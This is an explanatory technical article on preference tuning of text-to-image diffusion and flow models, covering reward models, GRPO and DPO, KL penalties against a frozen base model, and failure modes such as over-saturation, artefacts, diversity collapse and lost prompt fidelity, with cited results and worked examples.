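# Regularising preference tuning of text-to-image models against the frozen base model

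## What are preference tuning and the frozen reference model?

A text-to-image model is a neural network that makes a picture from a written description, the prompt. Most of its ability comes from pretraining on a very large collection of captioned images. Preference tuning is a shorter stage of training that follows. Developers adjust the pretrained model so that its images score higher on some measure of what people want, such as a model of human taste or a program that counts the objects in the picture. The pretrained model before this stage is the base model, and the score is the reward. Tuning by reinforcement learning, on rewards that a program can check, has become a common last step in training these models, according to Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*

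Every reward leaves something out, so training that only raises the reward can keep increasing the score while the images get worse. This is called reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking. The usual precaution is to keep an unchanged copy of the base model, called the reference model, and penalise the tuned model during training for departing from it. The weight on the penalty is called the anchor strength, written β. Bhatnagar studied a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned this way, with a small penalty.

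### How the model turns noise into an image

Diffusion models and flow-matching models both start from random noise and remove it in a series of denoising steps, often about 40. Write x_t for the partly noisy image at time t, x_0 for the finished image and c for the prompt. (In most of these systems x_t is a compressed code for the image, which a separate decoder turns into pixels at the end.)

In a diffusion model the network takes x_t, t and c as input and predicts the noise that x_t contains. The sampler subtracts a fixed multiple of that prediction, rescales the result and adds a little fresh noise. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, one of the first papers to tune a large text-to-image model by reinforcement learning, write the step as a draw from a Gaussian, or normal, distribution:

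$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=\mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights. The step is Gaussian because, once x_t is given, the network's output is fixed and the only random part is the fresh Gaussian noise. Adding fixed numbers to that noise moves its centre without changing its shape. The network sets the mean μ and a schedule chosen in advance sets the spread σ_t, so tuning changes only the mean.

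Flow-matching models, which include Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, instead predict a velocity. Training mixes a real image x_0 with pure noise x_1 along a straight line, x_t = (1 − t)x_0 + t·x_1, and the network learns the velocity x_1 − x_0, which points from image to noise. To generate an image, the sampler starts from noise at t = 1 and takes small steps against the predicted velocity. These steps are deterministic, so the starting noise completely determines the final image. This is convenient for users but awkward for reinforcement learning, which works by trying variations and comparing them.

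Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this by adding noise to every step and correcting the step's direction to compensate, so that the noisy images at each time t have the same distribution as under the deterministic sampler. Each step is then drawn from a Gaussian whose mean depends on the predicted velocity, just as the mean of a diffusion step depends on the predicted noise. With 40 steps, they could not tell the two samplers' images apart by eye. With the 10 steps they used in training to save time, colours drifted and fine detail blurred, but the images were still good enough to rank against one another.

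### The rewards and what they leave out

To build a learned preference score, researchers show people two or more images made from the same prompt c, record which they prefer, and train a network f to give the preferred image a higher score. In the usual form, the probability that people prefer image x to image y is sigmoid(f(x, c) − f(y, c)), where the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Three families of these scores recur in the experiments on anchoring.

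In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked trained annotators to rate images for match with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, and then rank them. This gave 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts. On held-out pairs, the ImageReward score agrees with people 65% of the time, which is close to the rate of about 71% at which the researchers agreed with one another. When Fan and colleagues compared the score with human labels, it was right more often about colour (86% of comparisons) than about the number of objects (74%).

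In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) trained PickScore on the choices of people who were making images for their own purposes. Their web app showed users two images for whatever prompt they typed and logged which one they chose. PickScore predicts these choices with 70.5% accuracy, against 68.0% for human experts who did not know what the user had in mind and 56.8% for random guessing. *Pick-a-Pic* reports that PickScore often picks a more attractive image than the general image-text model it was built from, though sometimes one that follows the prompt less faithfully. Collecting data through an open web app also affected what PickScore rewards, and *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) warns that tuning on PickScore can push a model towards sexual or otherwise unsafe images even when the prompt is innocent.

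The annotators for version 2 of the Human Preference Score (HPS) put image quality ahead of match with the prompt, as Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bias at the End of the Score*. Version 3, presented by Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) in *HPSv3*, uses a stronger vision-language model and 1.17 million comparisons, and its annotators considered the prompt as well as aesthetics. It still has at least part of the earlier weakness. In an example from *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026), HPSv3 gives a colour image the higher score even though the prompt asks for a black-and-white one.

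An aesthetic score does not even take the prompt as input, so it does not penalise a beautiful picture for showing the wrong subject. The commonly used one is a linear predictor on top of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. On the Pick-a-Pic test, the aesthetic score did exactly as well as random guessing.

All these scores have unintended biases. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a study of filling in missing parts of images, found that HPSv2 and PickScore favour certain levels of brightness, compositions and colour schemes. Abdel Magid and colleagues tested images of people by adjusting only the starting noise to raise the reward, leaving the image model's weights unchanged. This takes little compute and shows what a reward favours. When the reward was ImageReward or HPS, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the images of Black subjects as White after the adjustment. With PickScore,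 the share of images flagged as unsafe rose by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. Tuning the weights would use the same scores, but the effects may differ in size.

Rule-based rewards avoid judgements of taste by checking narrow criteria. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses template prompts such as "a photo of a bench left of a bear". An object detector finds the objects, simple geometry on their bounding boxes determines their relative position, and CLIP identifies the colours. The benchmark marks each image right or wrong, but Liu and colleagues give partial credit when they use it as a training reward. If the prompt specifies four giraffes and the detector finds three, the reward for counting is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

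To score lettering, the same paper runs text recognition on the image and counts the fewest character edits needed to turn the recognised text into the text the prompt asked for. The reward is 1 minus the ratio of that count to the length of the requested text, with a minimum of zero. A sign that should read "HELLO" but reads "HELO" earns 0.8.

Neither rule accounts for beauty, realism or the parts of the picture it does not check. A smeared, ugly giraffe scores as high as a fine one if the detector still recognises it. The rules also misjudge some of what they do check. When GenEval came out, it agreed with human annotators on 83% of images, close to the 88% at which annotators agreed with each other, but its detector had trouble with overlapping objects and clip art. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected over 23,000 human judgements for *GenEval 2* and found that GenEval has become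 less accurate with newer image models, scoring the best ones as much as 17.7 points too low. One cause is that the boxes around two objects can overlap heavily in a correct picture, such as one of a suitcase under a table, which GenEval would probably mark wrong.

The errors can also favour the tuned model. In Bhatnagar's comparison, a detector-based judge similar to the training reward missed more of the base model's correct images than of the tuned model's. In the first human check, it measured nearly twice the advantage for tuning that people did. Careful researchers therefore report held-out scores, which are not used in training. Liu and colleagues use four, including the aesthetic score, ImageReward and DeQA, a model that rates damage such as distortion and ruined texture.

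### Four ways to tune on preferences

*Reward-weighted supervised tuning* is the simplest method. The base model generates a fixed set of images, the reward scores them, and ordinary training continues on that set with more weight on the images that scored higher. The tuned model can only imitate good images that the base model already produces. Fan and colleagues tried this with 20,000 images and often got over-saturated colours, even with a penalty for deviating from the base model.

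*Reinforcement learning* lets the model generate new images as it changes. The state is the prompt and the current noisy image, the action is the next, slightly cleaner image, and the reward arrives only after the last step. The basic method, policy gradient, changes the weights so that the steps behind a high-scoring image become more probable:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r(x_0,c)]=\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x_0,c)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big]$$

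Because each step is Gaussian, its log-probability is easy to compute. The formula never differentiates the reward, so the reward can be any number, such as a count of giraffes. Most recent work uses a variant called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It draws a group of images from one prompt, 24 in Liu and colleagues' experiments, then subtracts the group's average reward from each image's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. With four images and rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the first two get +1 and the others −1, and every denoising step of an image receives that image's value. GRPO began in language-model training, where it was attractive because it needs no second network to estimate how good a half-finished answer is.

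*Backpropagation through the reward* uses more information. A learned preference score is itself a neural network, so one can calculate how each pixel should change to raise the score and pass that signal back into the image model's weights. Passing it through all the denoising steps takes a lot of memory and can be numerically unstable. Xu and colleagues therefore stop at a random step between the 30th and 40th of 40, predict the final image from there, and send the gradient back through that one step. They chose late steps because they had noticed that ImageReward's scores only distinguish good images from bad ones after about 30 steps. This method doesn't work with a plain object count or an edit distance, which have no useful gradient.

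*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains on pairs of images for the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred image relative to the rejected one, and its loss includes the reference model. It needs no reward model if people have labelled the pairs. Liu and colleagues instead paired the highest- and lowest-scoring images in each group. DPO did better when the model used to generate the images was updated every 40 steps than when they used the pretrained model throughout. GRPO did much better than both versions of DPO and the supervised methods, though the comparison was made by the inventors of the winning method.

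### KL divergence

A penalty for leaving the base model needs a measure of distance between two models that both produce random outputs. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Draw a sample from distribution p, ask how much more probable it is under p than under q, take the logarithm, and average over many samples:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

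The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping p and q generally changes the result, so it is not a distance in the usual sense. When the tuned model is p, the penalty is large if that model often produces outputs that the reference would almost never produce.

For most pairs of distributions this average is hard to calculate. Two Gaussians with the same variance are a fortunate exception. Let their means be μ_p and μ_q and let both have variance σ² in every direction. The normalising constants cancel in the ratio, which leaves

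$$\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}=\frac{\|x-\mu_q\|^2-\|x-\mu_p\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Now average over samples from p. In d dimensions the squared distance of a sample from its own mean μ_p averages dσ². Its squared distance from μ_q averages dσ² plus ‖μ_p − μ_q‖². The dσ² terms cancel, and

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\frac{\|\mu_p-\mu_q\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The divergence is the squared distance between the means divided by twice the variance. Suppose the means differ by 0.1. With σ = 0.5 the divergence is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and with σ = 0.1 it is 0.01/0.02 = 0.5. The same difference in means produces a divergence 25 times as large at the lower noise level.

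Given the same noisy image and prompt, the tuned model and the reference each define a Gaussian for the next denoising step. The noise schedule gives both Gaussians the same variance, so only their means can differ, and the penalty at that step measures how far apart the two networks' predictions are.

### Holding a reference model

The most direct approach is to load the base model twice, then train one copy and keep the other frozen. At each denoising step used to compute the penalty, both copies process the same input, but the gradient flows only through the copy being trained. This requires memory for a second set of weights and an extra pass through the network.

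Low-rank adapters (LoRA) remove most of the extra memory use. The original weights stay frozen, and training changes only a small addition to them. Where the network has a weight matrix W, the tuned model uses W + BA, up to a constant factor on BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million numbers, while a rank-32 adapter for it has 64,000. Fan and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 this way, and Liu and colleagues used rank 32 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Because training leaves W unchanged, the network gives the base model's prediction if it skips the BA term. The two models can therefore share one copy of the large weights, although the base prediction still requires an extra pass. After training, the developer can merge the adapter into W, as Bhatnagar did, so that generating an image takes no more computation than with the base model.

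In GRPO, the reference model is easy to confuse with another stored model, the recent version of the tuned model that generated the current batch of images. GRPO divides the tuned model's probability for each step by that version's probability and clips the ratio, which keeps each update small. But that version is replaced as training proceeds, so many small updates can still take the tuned model far from the base model. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) adds to the confusion by putting the reference model in the denominator of this ratio, where the original Flow-GRPO formula has the recent version.

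The idea of a frozen reference came from work on language models. Fan and colleagues credit Stiennon and colleagues (2020), who worked on summarisation, and Ouyang and colleagues (2022), who worked on following instructions. Both groups trained language models on human feedback, with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model.

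## What goes wrong when the tuned model drifts too far?

Tuning is meant to change a model's outputs, so drift is not a fault in itself. Stable Diffusion 1.5 tends to produce whiskey-related pictures for the prompt "Four roses", which is also the name of a whiskey brand. After Fan and colleagues tuned the model on this prompt with ImageReward, it produced flowers and its score rose from −0.52 to 1.12. Most users would call that an improvement, so a definition of over-optimisation has to distinguish such drift from harmful drift.

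### A definition relative to the base model

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give such a definition for reinforcement learning in general. It carries over to image models if the prompt counts as the situation and the finished image as a single action. Write R(x, c) for the true objective, meaning how good image x really is for prompt c, and r(x, c) for the reward that stands in for it. Let J_R(p) be the average of R over prompts and over images from model p, and J_r(p) the same average for r. The reward r is hackable relative to the base model if both of these hold:

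$$\operatorname{corr}_{x\sim p_{\text{base}}}(r,R)>0$$

$$J_R(p^*)<J_R(p_{\text{base}})\quad\text{for some }p^*\in\arg\max_p J_r(p)$$

The first condition is that, among images from the base model, higher reward goes with higher quality. Without it, the definition would cover cases such as r = −R, which nobody would choose as a reward. The second condition is that some model with the highest possible reward is worse than the base model on the true objective. The base model is a natural threshold because a developer whose tuned model is worse than the base model would have done better not to tune.

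A small invented example satisfies both conditions. Suppose that for some prompt the base model makes three kinds of image:

| Kind of image | Share of base model's images | Reward r | True quality R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Vivid | 49% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Garish | 1% | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Reward and quality have a correlation of about 0.55 on the base model's images, so the reward looks sound when checked on them. But the model that maximises the reward makes only garish images, which raises the average reward from 0.50 to 0.9 and lowers the average quality from 0.55 to 0.2. The problem doesn't show up in the check because the base model rarely makes garish images.

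A hackable reward does not necessarily harm every run. Training that stopped once most images were vivid would have raised both numbers. Over-optimisation depends on the reward and on how far training pushes it.

Laidlaw and colleagues checked the definition in five settings, including traffic control, insulin dosing and a chatbot tuned on human preferences. In all five, the reward correlated with the true objective under the base policy, but unrestrained training pushed the true objective below the base policy's level. For the chatbot, where a larger and more robust reward model served as the true objective, the score fell from 16.4 to 9.2. None of the five settings involved images, and nobody can compute the true objective R for image generation.

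### Detecting it with held-out scores

Training raises the reward whether the images improve or get worse, so the reward curve cannot show which is happening. A held-out score can help if its errors differ from those of the training reward. If the reward rises while the held-out score falls below the base model's, the tuned model has probably learned to produce images that the reward overrates.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) give a clear example in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. They tuned FLUX.1-dev for 300 steps on HPS v2.1 alone, once with Flow-GRPO and once with DanceGRPO, another adaptation of GRPO to image models. They then evaluated the tuned models on seven other scores. Higher is better for every score.

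| Score | FLUX before tuning | After DanceGRPO | After Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2.1 (training reward) | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.367 |
| ImageReward | 1.670 | 1.664 | 1.703 |
| Q-Align (visual quality) | 4.922 | 4.930 | 4.969 |
| PickScore | 0.240 | 0.241 | 0.239 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.417 | 6.068 | 5.888 |
| DeQA (image damage) | 4.456 | 4.400 | 4.432 |
| CLIP (match with prompt) | 0.315 | 0.293 | 0.283 |
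| GenEval (objects and layout) | 0.663 | 0.522 | 0.517 |

A developer who had held out only ImageReward or Q-Align would have judged the Flow-GRPO run a success, even though GenEval fell by almost 15 percentage points. However, the Flow-GRPO settings came from a configuration that was stable for PickScore, so tuning them for HPS might have given a better result.

The reverse pattern appears when the training reward is a rule. *GARDO* (2025) includes runs with DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the predicted velocity directly and needs no step probabilities. As the model learned to score well on GenEval, its aesthetic score, PickScore and HPSv3 all fell. The problem therefore occurs even without GRPO, although GRPO may add to it. The survey by Liu, He and Li describes GRPO-Guard, which attributes part of the problem to the way GRPO clips probability ratios.

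### Stylisation and over-saturation

Learned preference scores, and HPS in particular, tend to push images towards a glossy, colourful look. Chen and colleagues show an oily, over-rendered image made for a prompt that asked for minimalism. A human gave it a low score, but HPS v2.1 gave it a high one. When they added "realistic" to the prompt that HPS compares with the image, the HPS score dropped. HPS can evidently detect the gloss but does not penalise it when given an ordinary prompt.

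Fan and colleagues ran the earliest direct test of whether a KL penalty prevents this. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the single prompt "A green colored rabbit", with and without the penalty, using ImageReward as the reward. They then averaged each model's ImageReward and aesthetic scores over 50 images. With reinforcement learning, the model tuned with the penalty scored high on both measures, while the model tuned without the penalty could produce over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes.

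The penalty was less useful in reward-weighted supervised tuning. Fan and colleagues tried two forms of it, each at four strengths:

- Adding a constant to every image's reward evens out the weights, so the model also imitates the base model's ordinary images. This raised the aesthetic score slightly, with no significant gain in visual quality even at the highest strength, and tended to lower ImageReward.
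- Penalising the squared difference between the two networks' predictions did more to reduce over-saturation, but at high strengths it cut ImageReward substantially.

Their explanation is that the supervised version applies the penalty only to its fixed set of training images, whereas reinforcement learning applies it to whatever the model currently produces. If the model starts making lurid rabbits, the penalty acts on them. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate this effect from other differences between the two methods.

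A test on one prompt can show that this failure happens and that a penalty can prevent it, but not how often it happens or how strong the penalty should be. Tuning on one prompt is also an extreme case, because the main experiments used 20,000 generated images for each prompt. When Fan and colleagues tuned on 104 prompts, they used 50,000 images in total and a penalty weight ten times smaller. ImageReward rose from 0.22 to 0.55 and the aesthetic score barely changed, from 5.39 to 5.43, but they report no run without the penalty for comparison. The rabbit test also has no human ratings, and an aesthetic score is a poor measure of whether a rabbit has the right shape.

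### Artefacts and deformed objects

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared the failures that different rewards produce. They tuned Janus-Pro, in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, for about 3,000 steps. Janus-Pro builds an image from a sequence of tokens, as a language model builds a sentence, so failures that it shares with diffusion models probably come from the rewards and not from the denoising process. There were four training rewards:

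- HPS, for human preference;
- Grounding DINO, a detector that finds the objects named in a text;
- ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt;
- HPS and Grounding DINO together.

Each run mainly improved the scores closest to its own reward. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score, lowered the scores for composition and match with the prompt, and produced vivid, over-saturated images. In the 1-billion version, the scores collapsed soon after step 1,200. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM produced simple scenes with the object in the centre and reduced the aesthetic score, HPS and DeQA. Training on the combined reward was steadier, but the images were still over-saturated. PickScore did not rise consistently under any of the four rewards.

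Models tuned on each of the four rewards produced deformed objects, such as tennis rackets with impossible geometry, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, each with a clean image and one containing artefacts for the same prompt. They then counted how often each score ranked the clean image higher, with a tie counting as half.

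| Score | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic score | 0.42 |
| DeQA | 0.51 |
| HPS | 0.53 |
| ORM | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward (their own) | 0.80 |

Grounding DINO and ORM gave tied scores on more than 70% of the pairs, because a deformed chair can still be detected as a chair. HPS performed at about chance level, and the aesthetic score performed below chance. The DeQA result is a problem because Flow-GRPO and other work use DeQA as a held-out check for this kind of damage. A stable DeQA score during training is therefore weak evidence that objects have kept their shape.

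ArtifactReward, the remedy in the same paper, is a question put to an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The question began as a single line asking whether the image has unrealistic artefacts. An automatic procedure then rewrote it repeatedly, using examples that the model had misjudged and keeping the versions that best separated clean images from flawed ones. This took only about 200 labelled images and no change to the model's weights. The reward is the probability of the answer "no", rescaled so that "yes" and "no" sum to one:

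$$R_{\text{artefact}}=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and "yes" 0.2, the image scores 0.75. The accuracy of 0.80 may overstate how well the method works if the test pairs overlap with the images used to develop the question.

Hong and colleagues added this reward to each of the four set-ups, and to T2I-R1, an existing recipe that combines four rewards. On the WISE benchmark, where GPT-4o rates the images, realism changed as follows:

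| Training reward | 1B, alone | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B, alone | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.495 | 0.558 | 0.593 | 0.645 |

ArtifactReward raised realism in every row. When HPS was part of the reward, it usually lowered the aesthetic rating, which fell from 0.653 to 0.582 for the 7-billion-parameter HPS model. The overall WISE score still improved in all ten comparisons. The main weakness of this evidence is that a vision-language model supplied the reward and another multimodal model judged the result. The two may have similar biases about what looks real, so human ratings would be more convincing.

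The paper's claim that all these rewards led to hacking also depends on a loose definition of the term. Hong and colleagues apply it to any run where the reward rises and other measures of quality fall. Under the stricter definition, with WISE realism as the true objective, none of the 1-billion-parameter runs in the table counts as hacking, because every reward left the small model more realistic than it began. In the 7-billion-parameter version, HPS and Grounding DINO each reduced realism below the base model's level. A likely reason for the difference is that the small model's realism started so low that even a crude reward improved it. If so, the same reward becomes riskier as base models improve.

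### Diversity collapse

A tuned model suffers diversity collapse when different random seeds give nearly the same picture for a prompt. The definition above does not cover this, because it averages quality over single images. A model that produced the same superb picture of a dog for every seed would maximise even the true objective. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* argues that a flawed reward is therefore not the only cause. When a single image has the highest reward, the exact solution to unrestrained maximisation is a Dirac delta, a distribution with all its probability on that image. Training also makes the loss of diversity hard to reverse, because the model learns only from images it generates and gets no signal about kinds of image it has stopped generating.

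#### Measuring diversity

The simplest measure is the average distance between images. Generate n images for one prompt, convert each to a list of numbers with an embedding network E, and average the squared distance over all pairs:

$$D=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\|E(x_i)-E(x_j)\|^2$$

The choice of network determines what counts as different. DreamSim is a common choice because it was tuned to match human judgements of visual similarity.

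The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2022, estimates how many distinct images a set contains. It starts from an n by n table K of similarities, where each image has similarity 1 with itself. If λ_1, …, λ_n are the eigenvalues of K/n, then

$$\text{Vendi}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

Ten identical images score 1, and ten images with no similarity score 10. Ten images score 2 if they form two equal groups, identical within each group and unrelated across groups. Average distance can miss this repetition, because two tight clusters far apart still have a large average distance.

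*Beyond the Dirac Delta* applies both measures to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned with PickScore as the reward, using 40 images for each of 40 prompts. It also reports recall, roughly the share of the base model's range of images that the tuned model still covers.

| Model | DreamSim distance | Vendi score | Recall | Reward (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.647 | 72.7 | 1.00 | 0.173 |
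| GRPO | 0.376 | 36.2 | 0.07 | 0.735 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.401 | 39.1 | 0.08 | 0.741 |

The base model's Vendi scores exceed 40, so the calculation must pool images from different prompts. A model that made one fixed image for each of the 40 prompts could score at most 40, and both tuned models score below that. This does not prove that they make only one image for every prompt, because images for different prompts also resemble one another, but the loss of diversity is clearly severe.

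The KL penalty recovered less than a tenth of the lost DreamSim distance, without lowering the reward. That is a weak result for the standard safeguard, at least at the strength used here, but the comparison comes from researchers proposing a rival method, who had no particular reason to search for the best penalty. DiverseGRPO, which gives extra reward to rarer kinds of images, kept a little more of the distance (0.440). Some of the loss may also be desirable, because the base model's variety includes images that ignore the prompt, and recall falls when those images disappear.

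#### How a reward's taste narrows the outputs

Chen and colleagues attribute more of the problem to the reward. They argue that every learned reward has biases that raise the score regardless of the prompt, such as HPS v2.1's bias towards glossy images. Because one look raises the score on almost every prompt, the model learns to apply it everywhere. They call this preference mode collapse. They think the usual remedies only weaken the pull towards the favoured look, without changing its direction.

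They built DivGenBench to measure this. It has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four kinds of variety:

- **Faces.** Prompts specify age, ethnicity, gender and features. The measure is the average similarity between face embeddings, so lower is better.
- **Art styles.** Prompts name one of 27 styles. The measure estimates how much of a large collection of real paintings the generated images come close to, relative to a second set of real paintings.
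- **Layout.** Prompts ask for two to five of some object. The measure is one minus the average overlap between object positions in images from the same prompt.
- **Tone.** Prompts ask for particular brightness, contrast or saturation. The measure adds up the standard deviations of the three.

| Measure (reward: HPS v2.1) | FLUX before tuning | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO | D²-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
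| Faces ↓ | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| Styles ↑ | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.253 |
| Layout ↑ | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 | 0.636 |
| Tone ↑ | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO lost about three quarters of the base model's coverage of styles. When 20 evaluators chose which of five models best delivered the variety of tone that the prompts requested, they picked untuned FLUX 26.7% of the time and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. But only the layout measure compares images made from the same prompt. The other three test whether images change when the prompt changes, so they measure prompt fidelity as much as diversity across seeds.

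D²-Align, the last column of the table, is the method that Chen and colleagues propose. HPS v2.1 scores an image by the cosine similarity between an embedding of the image and an embedding e of the prompt. D²-Align replaces e with a corrected version, using a learned vector b:

$$e_\pm=\frac{e\pm b}{\|e\pm b\|},\qquad \tilde e=e_-+\omega\,(e_+-e_-),\quad \omega=1.5$$

The first stage freezes the image model and trains b for 3,000 steps to raise the corrected score of the frozen model's images. The second stage freezes b and tunes the image model on the corrected reward for 20 steps. The tuned model scored higher than the base model on all four kinds of variety and raised HPS to 0.343, less than the 0.367 that Flow-GRPO reached.

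Chen and colleagues interpret b as a correction for the reward's bias. But the first stage uses images from the untuned model, so b shifts the target towards pictures that this model already makes, and the corrected reward may partly work by keeping the tuned model close to the base model. Short training might also explain some of the benefit, but not all of it, because the same procedure did worse on every measure they compared when it used the uncorrected reward, and adding b to DanceGRPO also improved its balance of quality and diversity.

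### Loss of prompt fidelity

Tuning a model on rewards for general appeal can make it follow prompts less closely. The HPS v2 annotators preferred image quality over match with the prompt, and training on HPS v2 magnifies that preference. In the runs by Chen and colleagues, the models tuned with DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO failed to render well-known characters such as Iron Man. They also produced their usual bright images when the prompt specified "low key" lighting or a black-and-white picture.

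Under Flow-GRPO, GenEval had dropped from 0.663 to 0.517, and adding a CLIP score to the reward raised it to 0.636. GenEval recovered less fully under DanceGRPO, reaching 0.581, and the CLIP score stayed below the base model's (0.286 against 0.315) even though it was now part of the reward.

As with realism, the effect of tuning seems to depend on the starting model. Prompts in the WISE benchmark require some knowledge of the world. For example, a request for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival should produce mooncakes. Hong and colleagues found that training on HPS raised consistency with these prompts from 0.242 to 0.296 in the smaller Janus-Pro but lowered it from 0.434 to 0.416 in the larger one. Combining HPS with the object detector raised the larger model's score to 0.478. The detector alone raised it only to 0.445, perhaps because checking for named objects helps little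 when the prompt doesn't name the object to be drawn.

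## Why does a penalty for leaving the base model help?

Under the KL penalty, an image counts for less in training if the tuned model makes it much more often than the reference model would. This training goal is simple enough that we can work out exactly which model is best under it. Most of the arguments for and against the penalty follow from that result.

### The objective and its solution

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. Let p(x) be the probability that the tuned model makes image x, and p_ref(x) the probability that the reference model makes it. Training tries to maximise

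$$J(p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

The solution takes only a few lines. The version here follows the proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026), and *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) applies the same algebra to the finished images of a text-to-image model. First write the KL divergence as an average, so that both terms sit inside one expectation:

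$$J(p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[r(x)-\beta\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution, but it does not sum to 1. Dividing it by its total, Z, gives one that does:

$$p_\beta(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_x p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

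Substituting this back in leaves

$$J(p)=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_\beta)+\beta\log Z$$

Z does not depend on p, and a KL divergence is zero only when its two distributions are identical. So as long as Z is finite, p_β is the only optimal model. Its probability of generating an image is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by Z.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats tuning with a KL penalty as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as evidence about which outputs are good. Lowering the penalty's weight, β, strengthens the evidence relative to the prior. An image that has zero probability under the base model still has zero probability after the update, whatever its reward.

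Nobody can compute Z for a real image model, since it is a sum over every possible image. It cancels, however, when one compares two images:

$$\frac{p_\beta(x_1)}{p_\beta(x_2)}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x_1)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_2)}\;e^{(r(x_1)-r(x_2))/\beta}$$

When β is very large, the exponential is close to 1, so the best model is nearly the reference and tuning changes little. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the images with the highest reward among those the reference can generate. If several images tie for the highest reward, they share the probability in proportion to their probabilities under the reference.

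### An invented example

Suppose the base model makes three kinds of image for some prompt. Plain, faithful images have probability 0.90 and reward 1.0. Glossy, faithful images have probability 0.0999 and reward 1.5. The remaining images, with probability 0.0001, are artefacts that the reward model wrongly scores at 4.0.

At β = 0.5, the plain images get a weight of 0.90 × e² ≈ 6.65, the glossy ones 0.0999 × e³ ≈ 2.01, and the artefacts 0.0001 × e⁸ ≈ 0.30. The total is about 8.95, so artefacts make up 3.3% of the best model's images. The same sum at other strengths gives:

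| β | Plain | Glossy | Artefacts | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 90% | 10% | 0.01% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 84.4% | 15.4% | 0.2% | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 74.3% | 22.4% | 3.3% | 1.21 |
| 0.4 | 63.0% | 24.4% | 12.6% | 1.50 |
| 0.3 | 24.8% | 14.6% | 60.7% | 2.89 |
| 0.2 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 99.4% | 3.98 |

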